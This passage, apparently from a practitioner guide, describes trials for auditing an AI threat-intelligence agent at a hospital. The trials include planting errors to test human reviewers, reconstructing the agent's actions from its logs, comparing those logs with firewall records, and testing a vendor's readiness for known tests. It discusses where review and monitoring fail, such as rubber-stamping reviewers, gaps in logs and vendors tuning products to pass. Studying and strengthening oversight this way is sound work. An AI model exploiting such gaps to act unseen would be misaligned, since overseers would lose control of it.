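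The SANS threat intelligence survey shows why the tester has to check the original source. SANS reports that 57% of programmes don't track their maturity over time, but SOCRadar's *2026 SANS CTI Survey Report* (2026), a summary by one of the survey's sponsors, reports that 57% do. An agent could therefore cite SOCRadar correctly and still contradict SANS, which ran the survey.

2. **Remove a key source.** The tester chooses ten cases that depend heavily on one original source. She runs the agent 20 times on the saved documents and 20 times without that source and its copies. With the invented figures used earlier, removing reports 1, 2 and 3 should lower the probability for Group A from 20% to about 8%, while removing only report 4 should raise it to 43%. The agent passes if its conclusion, likelihood or confidence moves in the right direction in at least nine cases, and if removing an irrelevant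 document makes little difference. Small changes don't count, because a fall from 13 runs naming Group A to 10 could easily be chance. A fall from 15 to 5 probably isn't.

3. **Plant errors.** A colleague inserts one mistake into each of 40 drafts and mixes them with 160 untouched ones in the reviewers' normal queue. The reviewers know that the hospital runs such tests but not when. The system must hold back every planted draft, even if a reviewer approves it. For drafts that could lead to a block or an accusation, reviewers should catch at least 37 of the 40, the lowest score that makes a true rate below 80% unlikely. They should also return no more than 10% of the sound drafts, since they could catch every error by rejecting everything.

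4. **Have an outsider reconstruct a case from the log alone.** Infosecurity Magazine suggests taking one important action by an agent from the past week and answering five questions from existing records. They ask who the agent was, what it could do at the time, why the system allowed the action, what the agent had read, and whether the team could stop it and reconstruct the events. The hospital should give this task to someone who doesn't know the case, because the agent's own team can fill gaps from memory. The log passes if she can answer all five questions for three cases, within half a day each, and can list the relevant reports that the agent ignored. For the run on 4 May, she should find both report 4 and the refused request to block the domain.

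5. **Compare the log with independent network records.** The tester compares the agent's log with the firewall's, as described earlier, using 50 connections in each direction. The pass mark is 50 out of 50 both ways. She also makes the agent's account contact a harmless address that it has no permission to use, and a named person should respond within an hour. That is achievable, at least for specialists: Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's AI Security Institute contained an incident within an hour after its monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test system. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital's firewall won't see most of its connections. The vendor then has to supply separate network records, or the hospital should mark this step as untested.

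6. **Inspect review times and rejection rates.** The tester uses the last two weeks of the pilot, when the novelty has worn off. If experts find serious mistakes in 10% of drafts and reviewers reject only 1%, the reviewers catch at most a tenth of the bad drafts. The process passes if reviewers open the cited passages in at least 95% of the drafts with serious consequences, take long enough to have read them, and don't reject far fewer drafts than the error rate would require. The tester should look at each reviewer separately, because an average can hide one person who approves everything.

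### What 30 out of 40 means

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 40 planted errors, or 75%. With so few errors, luck could have moved the result in either direction. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.75), n is the number of planted errors (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 60% to 86%. If the hospital repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

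The hospital can conclude that its reviewers aren't just approving whatever they see and probably catch more than half of errors like these. It can also reject a vendor's claim that reviewers will catch 90%, at least for its own staff and this mix of errors. It can't tell whether the true rate is above or below 80%. The process therefore fails the suggested pass mark because there isn't enough evidence that it is good enough, though the test hasn't shown that it is inadequate.

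The 25% is the share of mistakes that reviewers miss, not the share of approved conclusions that are wrong, which also depends on how many mistakes the agent makes. If 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain a mistake, about 25 will get past the reviewers, or 14 to 40 given the interval. If only 10 do, two or three will get past.

A larger trial gives a more precise answer, but precision improves slowly with size. Catching 150 of 200 errors is also 75%, with an interval of about 69% to 80%. The hospital would have to plant five times as many errors to roughly halve the interval's width.

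It may learn more by looking at which errors the reviewers missed. Suppose half of the planted errors were wrong file fingerprints and half were copied reports that the draft counted as independent:

| Planted error | Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file fingerprint | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Copies counted as independent | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |

These reviewers are good at comparing strings but miss about half of the errors that led to the wrong conclusion about Group A. The hospital should change the review screen to mark copies, then repeat that part of the trial.

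The calculation also assumes that the 40 results are independent. If one tired reviewer missed nine of the ten, the results mostly reflect her workload, and the interval understates the uncertainty about the whole team.

### Is the trial worth the cost?

Here is a rough estimate of the extra work:

| Step | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trace claims | 60 claims, 10 minutes each | 10 |
| Remove sources | 10 cases, 1 hour each | 10 |
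| Plant errors | 40 errors, 1 hour each, including the extra review | 40 |
| Reconstruct cases | 3 cases, 4 hours each | 12 |
| Compare records | 100 connections, 3 minutes each | 5 |
| Inspect reviews | One set of records | 5 |
| Total | | 82 |

This would take one person about two weeks, which is a lot for a small team. SANS found that most formal threat intelligence teams have fewer than four full-time employees. Lack of time for new processes was one of the two most common obstacles in its survey, at 44%.

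A small team can start with the reconstruction, which takes 12 hours and can rule out a product before anyone plants an error. The team can also match the trial to the risk the agent poses. Infosecurity Magazine points out that an agent that only summarises public documents doesn't need the same controls as one that can change records or reach live systems. Several hospitals could share the cost of testing the same agent, but each would have to test its own reviewers, because their skills and workloads differ.

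### Can vendors prepare for it?

Vendors can tune a product for a known test. Some of that tuning gives buyers what they want, such as when a vendor starts saving copies of every report because buyers ask for them.

A product may work only in the demonstration. Sivasankaran (2026) writes in *The State of Agentic AI in Threat Intelligence* that many vendors can show agents working in controlled settings but only a handful can run them continuously in production. Sivasankaran is president of Cyware, which sells such a product, so the claim serves the company's interests. It is still a good reason to run the trial on live work. The hospital should choose the cases after the vendor has frozen the version being tested, use recent cases that the vendor hasn't seen, and withhold the answers from the vendor.

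The buyer should also reserve the right in the contract to repeat the trial after major updates, because a product that passed once could later behave differently. One practitioner interviewed by Karaosman and colleagues complained that nobody tells the team when a tool was last retrained or how its performance is measured.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

Planted errors may be easier to find than the agent's own. A colleague who invents a mistake may make it too obvious or write it in a slightly different style from the agent's. Reviewers may also look harder if they suspect a test.

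The hospital can make planted errors more realistic by copying real ones. The failures that Meng and colleagues labelled and the mistakes that the hospital's own analysts have corrected are good starting points. Before the trial, another analyst could try to pick out the planted errors from a list that mixes them with real ones. If she can do so easily, the colleague should rewrite the planted errors.

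A practitioner can also give the agent cases with known answers and let it make its own mistakes. Vasan and colleagues built their own cases because the raw evidence behind published threat reports is almost never available. They ran 49 malware samples in an isolated system and re-enacted five real attack campaigns on a small test network. Two analysts then worked out the correct answers separately and resolved their disagreements. Few hospitals could do this alone, but a vendor or a group of hospitals could.

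The hospital can also check how well the planted errors predict the real ones. Suppose the reviewers returned 24 of the 160 untouched drafts, and an expert confirms that 12 of those contained a real mistake. If the reviewers caught 75% of the real mistakes too, there were about 16 in total:

12 / 0.75 = 16

About 4 real mistakes should then remain in the 136 drafts the reviewers approved. The expert rereads those drafts and finds 9, so the reviewers caught 12 of 21 real mistakes, or 57%, compared with 75% of the planted ones.

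The interval for the 57% is about 37% to 76%, so the difference could still be due to chance. The expert may also have missed some mistakes, which would make even 57% too high. Rereading the drafts takes 68 hours at half an hour each, so a small team may prefer to reread a random sample. The hospital should plan its controls around the 57% until it has more data.
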